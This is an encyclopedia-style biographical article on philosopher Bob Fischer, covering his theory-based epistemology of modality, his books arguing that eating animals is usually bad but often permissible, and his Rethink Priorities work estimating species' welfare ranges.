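# Bob Fischer: philosopher at Texas State University and researcher at Rethink Priorities

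## Education and academic career at Texas State University

Robert William (Bob) Fischer is an American philosopher and a professor at Texas State University in San Marcos. He first worked on the theory of knowledge and moved into animal ethics during the 2010s. Since 2021 he has also worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018 that advises funders and charities on where their resources do the most good. Readers outside philosophy tend to know him through this work. A foundation choosing between better housing for hens and a health programme for children needs a way to compare a bird's welfare with a person's, and Fischer has led an attempt to develop one. According to his faculty profile, he is particularly interested in research that "can serve real-world decision-making".

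This work often refers to sentience and effective altruism. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In a 2025 oral-history interview with the Conservation History Association of Texas, Fischer illustrated it by saying that animals can hurt, be bored or feel stressed, but can also lie in the sun and feel good. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Anyone who tries to do this and includes animals soon has to ask how much weight to give each of them.

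Fischer earned a BA in English and philosophy at the State University of New York at Geneseo (2001–2004) and a PhD at the University of Illinois Chicago (2006–2011), where W. D. Hart supervised his thesis, *Modal Knowledge, in Theory*. He told the Conservation History Association of Texas that he took no ethics courses in those years and was not interested in the subject. His mentors worked in epistemology, logic and the philosophy of science. He values what they taught him, but describes it as "entirely divorced from the work that I do these days".

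Fischer joined Texas State in 2011 as a senior lecturer and became an assistant professor in 2013, an associate professor in 2019 and a professor in 2024. His first awards were for teaching. According to Texas State University, he was Honors College Professor of the Year in 2013, and in 2014 he received the Presidential Distinction Award for Excellence in Teaching and a Golden Apple Award from the College of Liberal Arts. His first scholarship awards, a Presidential Distinction Award and another Golden Apple, came in 2017. He received a supplemental award for developmental leave in 2020–21, and in 2022–23 he won another Golden Apple for scholarship and a college award for research funding and sponsored programmes.

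### Knowing what is possible

The thesis, and the book that grew out of the same line of work, belong to modal epistemology, the study of how we can know what is possible or necessary, as opposed to what is actually the case. Antonella Mallozzi, Anand Vaidya and Michael Wallner begin their survey of the field, in the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), with an example. Mary wore her white dress to the party. She could have worn the red one, but she could not have worn a dress that was red and green all over at the same time. Anyone at the party could see what she wore, but it is much less obvious how anybody knows what she could or could not have worn.

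Philosophers care about such claims because many of their arguments depend on them. Descartes argued that mind and body are really distinct on the grounds that a mind could exist without a body. Berkeley held that nothing could exist unperceived. Philosophers of mind dispute whether there could be "zombies", creatures physically identical to human beings but without conscious experience. These debates concern metaphysical possibility, which is broader than the everyday sort. Current technology doesn't let anyone travel from Rome to New York in under three hours, and the laws of nature prevent any material object from moving faster than light. On the usual view, metaphysical possibility includes what could have been the case even if the laws of nature had been different.

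Philosophers have fairly good explanations of how we know ordinary claims about what is possible. Sonia Roca-Royes, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers alongside Fischer's, uses the example of an intact wooden table in her office. She knows it can break because she saw an earlier table of the same make and material break. Since the first table broke, it was possible for it to break, and since similar objects are liable to similar effects, the second table can break too. This reasoning is inductive and relies on nature being uniform.

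That method doesn't work for zombies or disembodied minds. Nobody has, for example, observed a near-twin of a human being that turned out to lack experience. In 1998, Peter van Inwagen drew a sceptical conclusion by comparing modal judgment with eyesight. People judge nearby objects well and distant ones badly, and past a certain range they should withhold judgment. He thought that many of the possibilities philosophers argue about lie past that range. Fischer accepts the distinction between ordinary claims and "extraordinary" ones, which are roughly the philosophical claims, and his theory explains what it would take to be justified in believing an extraordinary claim.

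### The theory-based account

Fischer (2016), in *A theory-based epistemology of modality*, starts from realism about modality, the view that there are facts about what is possible that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On his account, a belief that something is possible, necessary or impossible is justified if the believer justifiably believes a theory according to which it is so, and holds the modal belief on the basis of that theory. The second condition excludes a person who has an excellent theory but believes the modal claim on a hunch.

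A year later, in *Modal Justification via Theories*, Fischer (2017) added a third condition, that the believer must have no defeaters (reasons that undercut or outweigh the support for the belief). In the article he had presented his conditions as sufficient for justification, but in the book he claimed that they are also necessary, at least for the "interesting" modal claims that philosophers dispute, so a person who lacks a suitable theory lacks justification. Most of the controversy concerns this stronger claim. Fischer abbreviates the view as TEM, for theory-based epistemology of modality.

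People believe that no material object can outrun light because relativity, a well-supported theory, implies it, not because they have tested every object or have a special faculty for detecting impossibilities. TEM applies the same reasoning to metaphysics. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, the choice between them depends on theoretical virtues, the features other than fit with the data that make one theory better than another. Simplicity is the standard example. Philosophers call this reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It involves accepting the theory that best accounts for the facts, along with whatever that theory implies about matters nobody has observed. Fischer gives one chapter of the book to theory selection and another to how TEM itself scores on the theoretical virtues. About a third of the works he cites in the 2016 article come from the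 philosophy of science, which shows the influence of his graduate training.

Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner illustrate the rule with mind-body dualism, the view that minds are distinct from bodies. Suppose someone claims that dualism is metaphysically possible, whether or not it is true. On Fischer's rule, that person needs a justified theory that implies this possibility. Dualism itself would qualify if it were justified, since whatever is actual is possible. But a rival theory identifies every mental state with a brain state. Saul Kripke argued that identities of the right kind hold necessarily if they hold at all. For example, Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus, and Venus is necessarily Venus. If the identity between mind and brain is of this kind, the rival theory implies that dualism is impossible as well as false.

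So the two theories disagree about what is possible as well as what is actual, and choosing between them settles both questions. If they are otherwise equal and the identity theory is simpler, because it needs one kind of thing and dualism needs two, then nobody is justified in believing dualism. Nor is anyone justified, by that route, in believing that dualism is possible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version of the example requires the theory to imply dualism, which is stricter than Fischer's rule. A materialist might hold that minds are in fact physical but need not have been, and a well-supported theory of that sort would justify the possibility claim without making anyone a dualist. Dualists reject the condition "all else being equal". They say that a theory with only brain states leaves conscious experience unexplained, and explanatory power is a virtue too. TEM doesn't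 settle that dispute, but it does change the order of argument. Descartes used the possibility of a mind without a body as a premise in his argument for dualism. Under Fischer's rule, he can't use that premise until he has a justified theory that implies it, and if that theory is dualism itself, the argument is unnecessary because he has already justified its conclusion.

### Caution and its critics

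Under a rule this strict, people have fewer justified beliefs about remote possibilities than many philosophers suppose. Fischer concedes this. He argues that TEM supports van Inwagen's scepticism better than van Inwagen's own argument does, and he counts that in the theory's favour. He also contends that popular alternatives, which base modal knowledge on sources such as conceiving or imagining, cannot easily provide more justification than TEM does, so if he is right, TEM's strictness is no reason to prefer them.

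Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner's objection, which they call the Priority Question, is about which must be justified first, the theory or the modal claim. Their example is Berkeley, who finds it inconceivable that a tree should exist with nobody perceiving it. If finding something inconceivable justifies believing it impossible, then Berkeley has justification for believing that nothing, trees included, can exist unperceived. That is more or less idealism, the view that to exist is to be perceived, so he has acquired justification for a theory from a modal claim. TEM appears to require him to have a justified belief in idealism first. Yet philosophers sometimes seem to reason as Berkeley does, from what they can or cannot conceive to a theory that makes sense of it.

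How much this damages TEM depends on the supposition about inconceivability. A defender of TEM can reject it for extraordinary claims on van Inwagen's grounds that a failure to conceive of something so far from ordinary experience may reveal more about the thinker than about the world. Berkeley is also an awkward example, since few philosophers now accept his conclusion, although a justified belief can be false. A defender who disallows conceiving for the hard cases must still explain why it has seemed to work, since it is among the oldest and most widely used methods in philosophy.

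Fischer is more conciliatory at the end of the book, where he suggests that TEM need not compete with the other accounts and can supplement them. One way to develop this idea would be to let conceiving supply some of the evidence that theories have to explain. Berkeley's failure to imagine an unperceived tree would then be a datum, which idealism explains well but other theories may explain better. Theories would still be central on this approach. But if conceiving can justify an extraordinary claim without any theory behind it, the "only if" in Fischer's rule must be dropped.

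Stephen Biggs reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in June 2017, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to that review, and to a later discussion by Wirling, for further criticism. Biggs's own view is close to Fischer's. In 2011 he proposed an abductive account on which someone has at least provisional justification for believing that something is possible if they have justification for believing that a theory best explains some fact and that the theory implies the possibility. Biggs offered this only as a sufficient condition, which leaves open that justification sometimes comes in other ways, so the Berkeley case is not a counterexample to it.

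Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner raise a different question for Biggs that applies equally to Fischer. Theories often include assumptions about what is possible or necessary. If a theory justifies a modal belief only because of such an assumption, part of the original problem remains. An abductivist can reply that the assumption gains support along with the rest of the theory, by helping to explain things, much as physicists accept the laws in a successful theory together with its other parts. Much of Fischer's view depends on the harder question of whether metaphysical theories ever gain support in the way that physical theories do.

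### From possibility to animals

Fischer's interest in animals began outside his profession. In the interview with the Conservation History Association of Texas, he recalled driving down a highway with his wife in his mid-twenties and passing a truck full of pigs on the way to slaughter. She began to tear up, and he suggested that they try eating differently for a month or so. He started reading about the food system. He singles out *The Ethics of What We Eat*, in which Peter Singer and Jim Mason compare different ways of eating and of rearing animals. For some years he kept this interest separate from his research.

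Fischer came to animal ethics through teaching. When he started teaching, he found that the treatment of animals was a good way to introduce basic moral questions about who counts, how much and why, and how demanding our obligations are. He says that his career "just completely pivoted" in 2011, the year he arrived at Texas State, and that animal ethics has taken up almost all his time since.

His publications changed more slowly. An article with the same title as his thesis appeared in 2012, and one on theory selection in modal epistemology in 2015. The 2016 article and the 2017 book followed, along with *Modal Epistemology After Rationalism* (2017), a collection he edited with Felipe Leon. As late as 2018 he published a paper on C. I. Lewis and the Benacerraf problem, the puzzle of how anyone could know about things that have no causal contact with us. He was also publishing on animals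 by 2015, when he and Ben Bramble published their collection *The Moral Complexities of Eating Meat* with Oxford University Press. He published in both fields for several years, which suggests that his attention shifted in 2011 but his output shifted later.

Fischer told the Conservation History Association of Texas that he much prefers writing with others to writing alone, and that co-authors have repeatedly brought him subjects he had never planned to take up, including wildlife. He wrote about food first, and published *The Ethics of Eating Animals* in 2020. He says he eventually felt he had nothing more to say about it, and he turned to conservation, companion animals and zoos. He joined Rethink Priorities in 2021 and has since taken posts at organisations concerned with insects and with the economics of animal welfare.

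## Books on eating animals and on animal ethics

Fischer set out to write a book showing that every major ethical theory requires people to be vegan. The book he wrote, *The Ethics of Eating Animals* (Fischer, 2020), argues that intensive farming wrongs huge numbers of animals, but that most people still have no duty to follow any particular diet. Donald Bruckner, a philosopher at Penn State whose endorsement Routledge prints with the book, wrote that Fischer "follows the reasons to the conclusions they support", even though Fischer had hoped for other conclusions. The subtitle, *Usually Bad, Sometimes Wrong, Often Permissible*, relies on a distinction between bad and wrong. Roughly, an act is bad if something counts against it, and wrong only if a person must not do it.

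The dispute is about people who have plenty of food to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* points out that moral vegans don't have to think it is wrong to eat an egg when nothing else will save your life. Fischer's claim is likewise about most people in wealthy Western countries.

He does not defend the farms. Early in the book he examines the lives of cows, pigs and chickens, including low-level stress as well as acute pain, and then producers' incentives. In a 2025 interview with the Conservation History Association of Texas, he said of these incentives that consumers want a lot of cheap meat and businesses have become very good at supplying it. He blames stocking density for the main welfare problems, arguing that nobody can give chickens good lives while packing 30,000 of them into a shed. American farms raise about 9.3 billion birds a year, nearly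 all of them intensively.

The chapter "Bad Arguments for Eating Animals" covers appeals to taste, health, human exceptionalism and the environment, and arguments about racism, classism and limited access to food. It also covers contractualism, the view that morality consists of rules that rational people could agree on. That view seems to leave animals out, since they cannot make agreements.

But even if it is wrong to farm chickens in this way, it doesn't follow that it is wrong to eat them, since the farmer has finished raising the bird before the shopper buys it. Anyone who argues for a duty to be vegan needs a further premise that connects producing animal foods with eating them, and Fischer thinks none of the main candidates works.

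### One shopper and nine billion birds

Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, so for them the connection between buying meat and harm to animals is causal. Michaelson gives the usual reasoning in *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*. Producers respond to demand, so when people buy less meat, fewer animals lead short and unhappy lives.

The causal inefficacy problem is the objection that one person's purchase is too small to change how many animals are farmed. Someone who gives up a chicken a week reduces annual demand by 52 birds out of 9.3 billion, or about one in 180 million, and producers don't adjust to changes that small.

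The standard reply uses expected value, the size of an effect multiplied by its probability. Suppose a supermarket orders chickens in batches of 100. One purchase in every hundred leads the manager to order another batch, and the rest make no difference. A shopper who doesn't know whether hers is that purchase has a 1 in 100 chance of adding 100 chickens to the order, so on average, buying one chicken adds one chicken (1/100 × 100 = 1). The same is true for batches of any size *n*, since 1/*n* × *n* = 1.

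Fischer calls this the order threshold solution and rejects it. Budolfson (2018) also rejects it in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, arguing against Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross, Shelly Kagan and Derek Parfit. The problem is that supply chains contain slack. Suppose the shop sells between 1,930 and 1,970 chickens a week, orders 2,000 and throws the rest away. The manager would cut the order to 1,900 only if sales fell below 1,880. One shopper's absence then matters only in a week when sales would otherwise have been exactly 1,880. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, the expected saving is 100/10,000, or a hundredth of a chicken.

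Both sides can agree that if all the shop's customers gave up chicken, the order would fall from 2,000 to zero, an average of about one bird per weekly purchase. But no single customer should expect to have that average effect, because one customer who stops buying today lowers sales only slightly from their current level, and that may not change the order.

Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, addresses the criticism that the real causal mechanisms are more complex than the expected-value reply assumes. This complexity does not clearly support the critics. Shoppers rarely know how close a shop is to a threshold, and a manager who sees average sales fall may eventually cut the surplus too. If so, permanently selling one fewer chicken a week should reduce orders by about one a week in the long run. Kahn, however, argues in *Veganism, Animal Welfare, and Causal Impotence*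 that it is not reasonable to expect a vegan diet to reduce animal suffering.

However, the utilitarian argument doesn't require each purchase to affect a whole chicken on average. A chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks, or roughly 1,000 hours, so a hundredth of a chicken is ten hours of life. If that life is as bad as Fischer believes, ten hours of it is a lot compared with the pleasure of one dinner. If the chance of affecting the order is 1 in a million, the figure drops to six minutes. The objection is strong only if the chance is very small, and we can't learn how small it is from a made-up supermarket.

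Fischer also has an argument about what he calls welfare thresholds. A change in the number of birds ordered matters to utilitarians only if it changes how well or badly some animal's life goes.

### Rights and complicity

On the rights view, which Tom Regan developed, animals have rights that nobody may violate for the sake of a greater total benefit. Its supporters think it avoids the utilitarian's difficulty, because buying meat can be wrong whether or not the purchase changes anything. Fischer disagrees, because farms and slaughterhouses violate the chicken's rights, while the shopper only buys the meat. He calls this separation the production/consumption gap. If each purchase caused another death, the gap would be easy to close, because the shopper would be like someone who commissions a theft. Without that causal link, rights theorists have to find another connection between the purchase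 and the violation.

Many of them appeal to complicity, the idea that a person can share in a wrong without causing it. Fischer examines several versions, including those of Tristram McPherson and Julia Driver, and finds none that closes the gap. The simplest version, that it is wrong to benefit from wrongdoing, fails because a patient who accepts a murder victim's heart benefits from the murder but does nothing wrong. The principle is more plausible if it also requires that the buyer pay the wrongdoer, but it then applies to many other goods, since somebody has probably been wronged somewhere along the supply chain of most phones and shirts.

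Buying a stolen bicycle is a better comparison for the rights theorist. The buyer didn't cause the theft, but ignores the owner's continuing claim to the bicycle. Nobody can return anything to a dead chicken, so a rights theorist who makes this comparison must identify a claim that still holds after the animal's death.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that eating animals involves using them as mere means, as though their own good counted for nothing. In a review of her *Fellow Creatures*, Fischer (2019) considers people who say they can't do anything for the animals and so choose what to eat on other grounds. These people may be disingenuous, and might do nothing even if they could, but until someone shows this, Fischer sees no clear reason to say that they are using a particular animal as a mere means. He still finds it plausible that eating animals is an objectionable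 way of using them, but he thinks explaining why will take more work.

Fischer also looks outside these two traditions, at virtue ethics, ecofeminism and arguments by analogy, including the comparison between factory farming and the Holocaust, and reaches the same conclusion about them.

### Roadkill, oysters and insects

Fischer then argues that even if he is mistaken and one of these links holds, people would have a duty to eat strange things rather than to be vegan.

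Growing crops kills animals too, such as mice that live in the fields. In 2003 Steven Davis argued that a diet with some free-range beef could therefore kill fewer animals than a diet of plants. Cochrane (2022), in *Veganism as political solidarity*, cites *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (2018), which Fischer wrote with Andy Lamey, as a counter to Davis. Fischer and Lamey argued that the number of deaths is very uncertain, partly for philosophical reasons. For instance, it isn't obvious whether deaths from farming should include a mouse caught by an owl after a harvester has stripped away the mouse's cover. Fischer's case for strange foods requires only that plant farming harms some animals and that certain animal foods harm fewer or none, so it doesn't depend on Davis's numbers.

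Bruckner defended eating roadkill in *The Moral Complexities of Eating Meat*, the collection that Fischer edited with Ben Bramble. Lamey's (2017) review of the book opens with the conclusion: "Vegans who do not eat roadkill are immoral." The most common reason for being vegan is to avoid unnecessary harm to animals. Eating a deer killed by a car does it no further harm, while growing the lentils that a vegan eats instead may have killed some mice. Bruckner applies the argument only to large animals such as deer and elk. The same reasoning covers freeganism, eating food that others have thrown away, because taking food from a dumpster does not increase demand.

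Oysters and mussels have no brain and may well feel nothing, so Fischer includes them as well. Insects are a harder case. Tyler Doggett noticed asides about bug-eating when he reviewed the collection for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and Fischer pursued the subject in a 2016 paper, *Bugging the Strict Vegan*. If insects are probably not conscious, a vegan who replaces some crops with crickets may expect to do less harm. But a meal of crickets takes far more animals than a meal of beef, so even a small probability that crickets can suffer adds up. Fischer has since become more careful. In *Interview with Bob Fischer*, a later Our Hen House podcast, he said there is enough evidence of insect sentience to justify caution about farming insects.

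Fischer also asks whether a rights view permits eating food from family farms and backyard hens, roadkill, discarded food, insects and hunted animals. A vegan might object that a hunter means to kill the deer, while a wheat farmer only foresees that mice will die. This objection relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm someone only foresees can be easier to justify than the same harm done on purpose. Fischer discusses the doctrine but does not think that a rights view leads to strict veganism.

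SHARC's *The best argument against veganism* finds real potential in arguments of this kind, which can also support cellular agriculture, the growing of animal products from cells. It adds that oysters or insects might feed large numbers of people, though roadkill probably could not. It also warns that people have used such arguments to defend practices that disrespect animals' rights. The worry applies even to roadkill. Like eating roadkill, eating a person killed by a car would cause no further injury, but most people would find it deeply disrespectful. A rights theorist may think that animals' bodies deserve some of the same respect.

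Vegans could also accept the argument and change very little. They might add oysters and the occasional discarded sandwich to their diet but still refuse ordinary meat. The case for strange foods therefore counts against strict veganism but gives almost no support to buying a factory-farmed chicken. To defend that purchase, Fischer needs his earlier claims about causation and complicity.

### Who has to be vegan

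Fischer thinks we have a collective obligation not to farm animals, but he denies that this obligation gives most individuals a specific diet. He thinks some people must still be vegan because they have joined a movement or formed a practical identity that requires it. A practical identity is a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living, such as being a parent or a doctor, and it brings duties that other people don't have. On his view, an animal activist who eats chicken fails to live up to her own commitment, even if her choice makes no difference to any chicken.

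This makes the duty depend on a choice, and a person could presumably end the duty by leaving the movement. Fischer thinks there are good reasons to join, but that they aren't strong enough to show that everyone must.

Critics can object that if we have a collective obligation to stop farming animals, people who keep eating chicken while others give it up are leaving the effort to them. That seems unfair even when it makes no difference, much as tax evasion is unfair although no single evader bankrupts the state. Fischer's view suggests an answer: most people have not yet joined any common effort to end animal farming, and the people he considers bound are the activists who have. But a critic can reply that a collective duty means little if anyone can escape it by not taking part.

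In *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, Schwarz (2025) defends a position close to Fischer's, suggesting that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory. It might go beyond the call of duty, express a virtue, or fulfil an imperfect duty, which leaves people some freedom over how and when to act on it. Schwarz argues that the usual responses to the inefficacy objection may support this weaker claim better than they support a strict obligation. Much of what Fischer says about activists also fits this claim, although he adds that some people do have an obligation.

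Justin Bernstein and Anne Barnhill reviewed the book at length in the journal *Ethics* in 2021, and Fischer discussed it that April in "Is veganism morally required?", an episode of *Knowing Animals*, a podcast hosted by the philosopher Josh Milburn. His practical advice since then has been moderate. He told the Conservation History Association of Texas that Americans could probably meet their nutritional and cultural needs with 75 per cent, or even 25 per cent, of the meat they now eat, and that this would relieve much of the pressure on animals and the environment, adding that "no one is saying none". This advice is consistent with his doubts about single purchases, because it concerns consumers' collective demand.

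### Teaching animal ethics

*Animal Ethics: A Contemporary Introduction* is a textbook, dated 2020 in Fischer's CV and 2021 in the CITI Program's *Bob Fischer, PhD*. Fischer wrote it as a practical introduction rather than a survey of the literature, drawing on philosophy, animal science, conservation biology, economics, ethology and law. It covers the classic topics and some that introductions often leave out, such as pest control. Jacquelyn Ann Kegley reviewed it for *Teaching Philosophy* in 2022, and Bobier's (2023) *Review of Bob Fischer's Animal Ethics* appeared in *Between the Species*.

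Fischer doesn't commit himself to a single moral theory in the textbook, for reasons he explained to Our Hen House. Philosophers build theories such as utilitarianism to fit their views on eating animals with their views on abortion, friendship, war and everything else. He sees the appeal, but he is "by temperament" suspicious of too much system, which he thinks can hide the details that make moral problems difficult. He prefers to start from the situations people face and work out what kinds of reasons bear on them. If his theory conflicted with his deep conviction that people should be kinder to animals, he would give up the theory first.

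Fischer admits that someone could use the same method to protect a bad habit. He says that people sometimes have to live with a tension between two convictions, but only if they have honestly found that they can't give up either, so wanting to keep eating hamburgers isn't enough.

He distinguishes two sources of hard cases. Some arise because people have already accepted a bad situation. For example, shelters have to decide when to euthanise homeless animals because there are so many and care is expensive, but earlier changes could have prevented the problem. Others would remain even in a society that took animals seriously, because people can't negotiate with the rats and mosquitoes that spread deadly diseases.

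He edited *The Routledge Handbook of Animal Ethics* (2020) with a similar interest in facts from outside philosophy. Most of the contributors come from other fields, such as animal science, ecology, economics, psychology, law and applied biology, and apply their own methods to questions that affect animals.

*Wildlife Ethics* (2023), a book on wildlife management and conservation, grew out of an invitation from Clare Palmer, a philosopher at Texas A&M University. Fischer and Palmer wrote it with Christian Gamborg, Jordan Hampton and Peter Sandøe. In his interview with the Conservation History Association of Texas, Fischer used alligator farming to illustrate a central difficulty in the field. Farms have relieved hunting pressure on wild alligators by supplying skin and meat more easily than hunters can. Someone who values alligators as a species may welcome this, even though the farmed alligators,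 unlike the species, can feel pain. People also value species for different reasons. A farm satisfies someone who only wants the form of life to survive, but it does little directly for someone who cares about alligators' role in a swamp. Fischer grants that farming helps wild populations indirectly, and calls it "a pretty sad conservation success".

In *What Do We Owe Other Animals?* (2024), Fischer debates Anja Jauernig. They agree that people often treat animals indefensibly and that all animals matter morally. Jauernig argues that all living beings matter equally and that we owe them compassion, which she thinks requires a vegan diet. Fischer denies that there is a duty to be vegan and argues that humans matter more than other animals. They disagree about how much a being's interests should count, which is a separate question from how much welfare the being can have. Someone could think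 that a pig's pain is as intense as a person's and still give the person priority.

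## Leading research on moral weights at Rethink Priorities

Since 2021, Fischer has worked at Rethink Priorities on partly empirical questions such as how intense a pig's pain can be. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded the organisation because they thought too few groups were comparing different ways of doing good. By its own count, it has grown from two people to more than 60 staff, who study subjects including animal welfare, global health and AI. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025) puts its core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million.

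Fischer kept his position at Texas State when he joined. Rethink Priorities listed him as a senior research manager in posts from 2022 and 2023. From January 2023 he led its new Worldview Investigations Team, which studies how to divide resources between causes under moral and empirical uncertainty. His title changed to senior researcher between June 2023 and the publication of his book *Weighing Animal Welfare* in 2024, and the staff page still listed him as a senior researcher in April 2026.

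By 2025 Rethink Priorities listed David Moss as director of worldview investigations, so Fischer's new title probably reflects a move from management back to research. Moss has since handed over the team to focus on comparing causes. The 2026 staff page lists Hayley Clatterbuck as a senior research manager and lists no director for the team.

### A common unit for hens and people

In its early research, Rethink Priorities investigated which invertebrates are sentient. Jason Schukraft then wrote five posts on whether sentient animals differ in how much welfare they can have. According to Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations Team*, these posts laid the foundation for the Moral Weight Project. Fischer led that project. The research ran from May 2021 to October 2022, and Fischer published the main results in January 2023 in *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*.

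Many funders measure health programmes in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. Averting one DALY is equivalent to giving someone one more year in full health. To compare a campaign against battery cages with a malaria programme, a funder has to express the hens' gain in DALYs too, which requires knowing how much welfare is at stake in a hen's life.

The project's answer relies on the welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst welfare that an individual can have at a time. If a human's welfare can run from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, the chicken's range is 10 per cent of the human's. Because a DALY refers to a year of ordinary good health, the team set the "best" human state at the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably well below the greatest happiness a person can feel.

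The team assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Humans can write novels and plan for retirement, but under hedonism those abilities widen the human welfare range only if they make pleasures or pains more intense. Fischer suspects they mostly make people's experiences more varied.

Many philosophers reject hedonism because they think that friendship, knowledge or achievement is good for people apart from how it feels. In a separate post, Rethink Priorities concluded that someone who rejects hedonism might cut the animal estimates by about two-thirds, but not by much more, since most rival theories also treat pleasure and pain as very important. A cut of two-thirds would follow, for example, if experiences accounted for a third of the human welfare range and animals had none of the other goods. An animal whose experiences are half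 as intense as a human's would then have a welfare range of about 0.17 instead of 0.5.

One reader of the post thought this understated the problem, because someone might give life, freedom and love far more weight than that. Fischer replied that even if such goods made the human range 100 times larger relative to every other animal's, campaigns to change how companies treat animals would still look very good in many calculations. His reply depends on how many animals a campaign reaches per dollar, so it supports the campaigns but doesn't answer the objection to the estimates.

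The second assumption is unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Rethink Priorities calls the alternative, that some individuals' welfare matters more, "very hard to defend". Yet Fischer argued in his 2024 debate with Jauernig that humans matter more than other animals. The two positions are consistent only if the project's figures are a starting point that a funder may still discount based on species.

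### From traits to estimates

Nobody can directly measure how intense a hen's pain is, so the team began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. According to some theories, pleasure and pain represent things as good or bad in a way that motivates the animal. According to others, they let an animal compare different needs, such as food and safety, on a common scale, or they help it learn. If any of these theories is right, animals that represent the world in more complex ways, make more complex decisions or have richer emotions may have more intense experiences.

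The team then listed traits that could indicate such differences and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each one in 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. The resulting Welfare Range Table covers more than 90 traits. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop responding to something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else. Where possible, specialists reviewed the evidence and judged whether a species was more likely than not to have the trait. Where they found no relevant research, they entered "unknown".

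There were many unknowns, especially for invertebrates and emotional traits, and Rethink Priorities noted that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait. The team treated missing data as evidence against sentience and for a larger difference from humans, so little-studied species tend to score lower than they otherwise might.

To turn the table into numbers, the team built several models that made different assumptions about how traits relate to welfare. A very simple model might give an animal with half of the human traits a welfare range of 0.5. A different one could give some traits far more influence. The team left out four models:

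- the Equality Model, because critics could say it stacked the deck in favour of animals;
- the Quantitative Model, because too much of its data was missing;
- the Grouped Proxy Model and the JND Model, because they needed assumptions beyond the project's main ones.

The team combined the remaining eight models by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values to produce a spread of results instead of a single figure. A reader who asked about the procedure understood that the eight models had equal weight.

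The team then adjusted its estimates for the possibility that some animals fit more experience into a second than humans do. A possible sign of this is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to an animal. The team applied only a partial correction because Schukraft had put the chance that morally relevant differences in the rate of experience exist at about 70 per cent, and the chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks them at about 40 per cent. Finally, it adjusted each estimate for the probability that the species is sentient at all.

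### The numbers and how to use them

Rethink Priorities published these welfare ranges, in which a human's range is 1. They include both adjustments.

| Species | Median | Interval from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
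| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The intervals are so wide that a shrimp's range could be zero or larger than a human's. Some figures exceed 1 partly because the flicker test suggests that some animals experience things faster than people do.

The team's broader conclusions, unlike the table, assume that the animals are sentient. Given this and hedonism, the team was 70 per cent confident that no vertebrate on the list has more than double the welfare range of another. It was 65 per cent confident that these vertebrates' ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range, and 60 per cent confident that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of those of the nonhuman vertebrates. In the table, the median for pigs is about nine times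 that for salmon, but those figures also reflect doubts about whether fish are sentient, and Fischer suspects that the low fish scores are largely due to a lack of research.

A comparison between caged and cage-free hens shows how a funder might use a number from the table. In Rethink Priorities' illustration, an average caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be, and a cage-free hen is a quarter as badly off. These are assumptions for the sake of the example. The reform thus removes 25 per cent of the worst possible welfare loss for a hen. With the median for chickens, the gain is

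0.332 × 0.25 = 0.083 DALYs per hen per year.

Keeping twelve hens out of cages for a year would then be worth about as much as one year of healthy human life. At the 5th percentile, it would take 2,000 hens to match that year, and at the 95th, fewer than five. A funder who knows what each programme costs can see whether helping hens does more good for the money throughout that range or only in part of it.

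The calculation also assumes that an animal's worst state is as far below neutral as its best state is above it. If a chicken's welfare ran from −9 to 1 and a human's from −50 to 50, the chicken's relative range would still be 10 per cent. But a quarter of the chicken's negative range would be 2.25 units instead of 1.25, so the reform would be worth almost twice as much.

When the figures came out, some people took them to mean that one person is worth about three chickens. Fischer rejected this reading because the figures compare the possible intensity of welfare at a single moment, and humans live much longer than chickens. An animal with a welfare range half that of a human and a lifespan of 10 years can have a sixteenth of the total welfare of a human who lives 80 years. Another reader asked whether a person was worth around 50 chickens. Fischer agreed, provided that people's value lies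 only in the welfare they can have, that welfare is only a matter of pleasure and pain, and that indirect effects don't count. Readers also warned that the graph would mislead people who saw it without these conditions, and Rethink Priorities added a clarification to its Twitter thread.

### Criticisms and replies

The models treat traits as present or absent, though many come in degrees. Parental care, for example, differs between humans and chickens. Fischer accepts this limitation. Researchers could measure reversal learning by how fast an animal learns to switch, but he sees no way of scoring parental care without introducing a bias towards humans. He also says the results could change significantly if reversal learning turned out to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second.

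Fish and flies are understudied, and better research would probably raise the estimates for them. Scoring traits by degree would lower the estimates for some animals. Fischer says it is an open question how these corrections would balance, though the result would almost certainly differ from the published figures.

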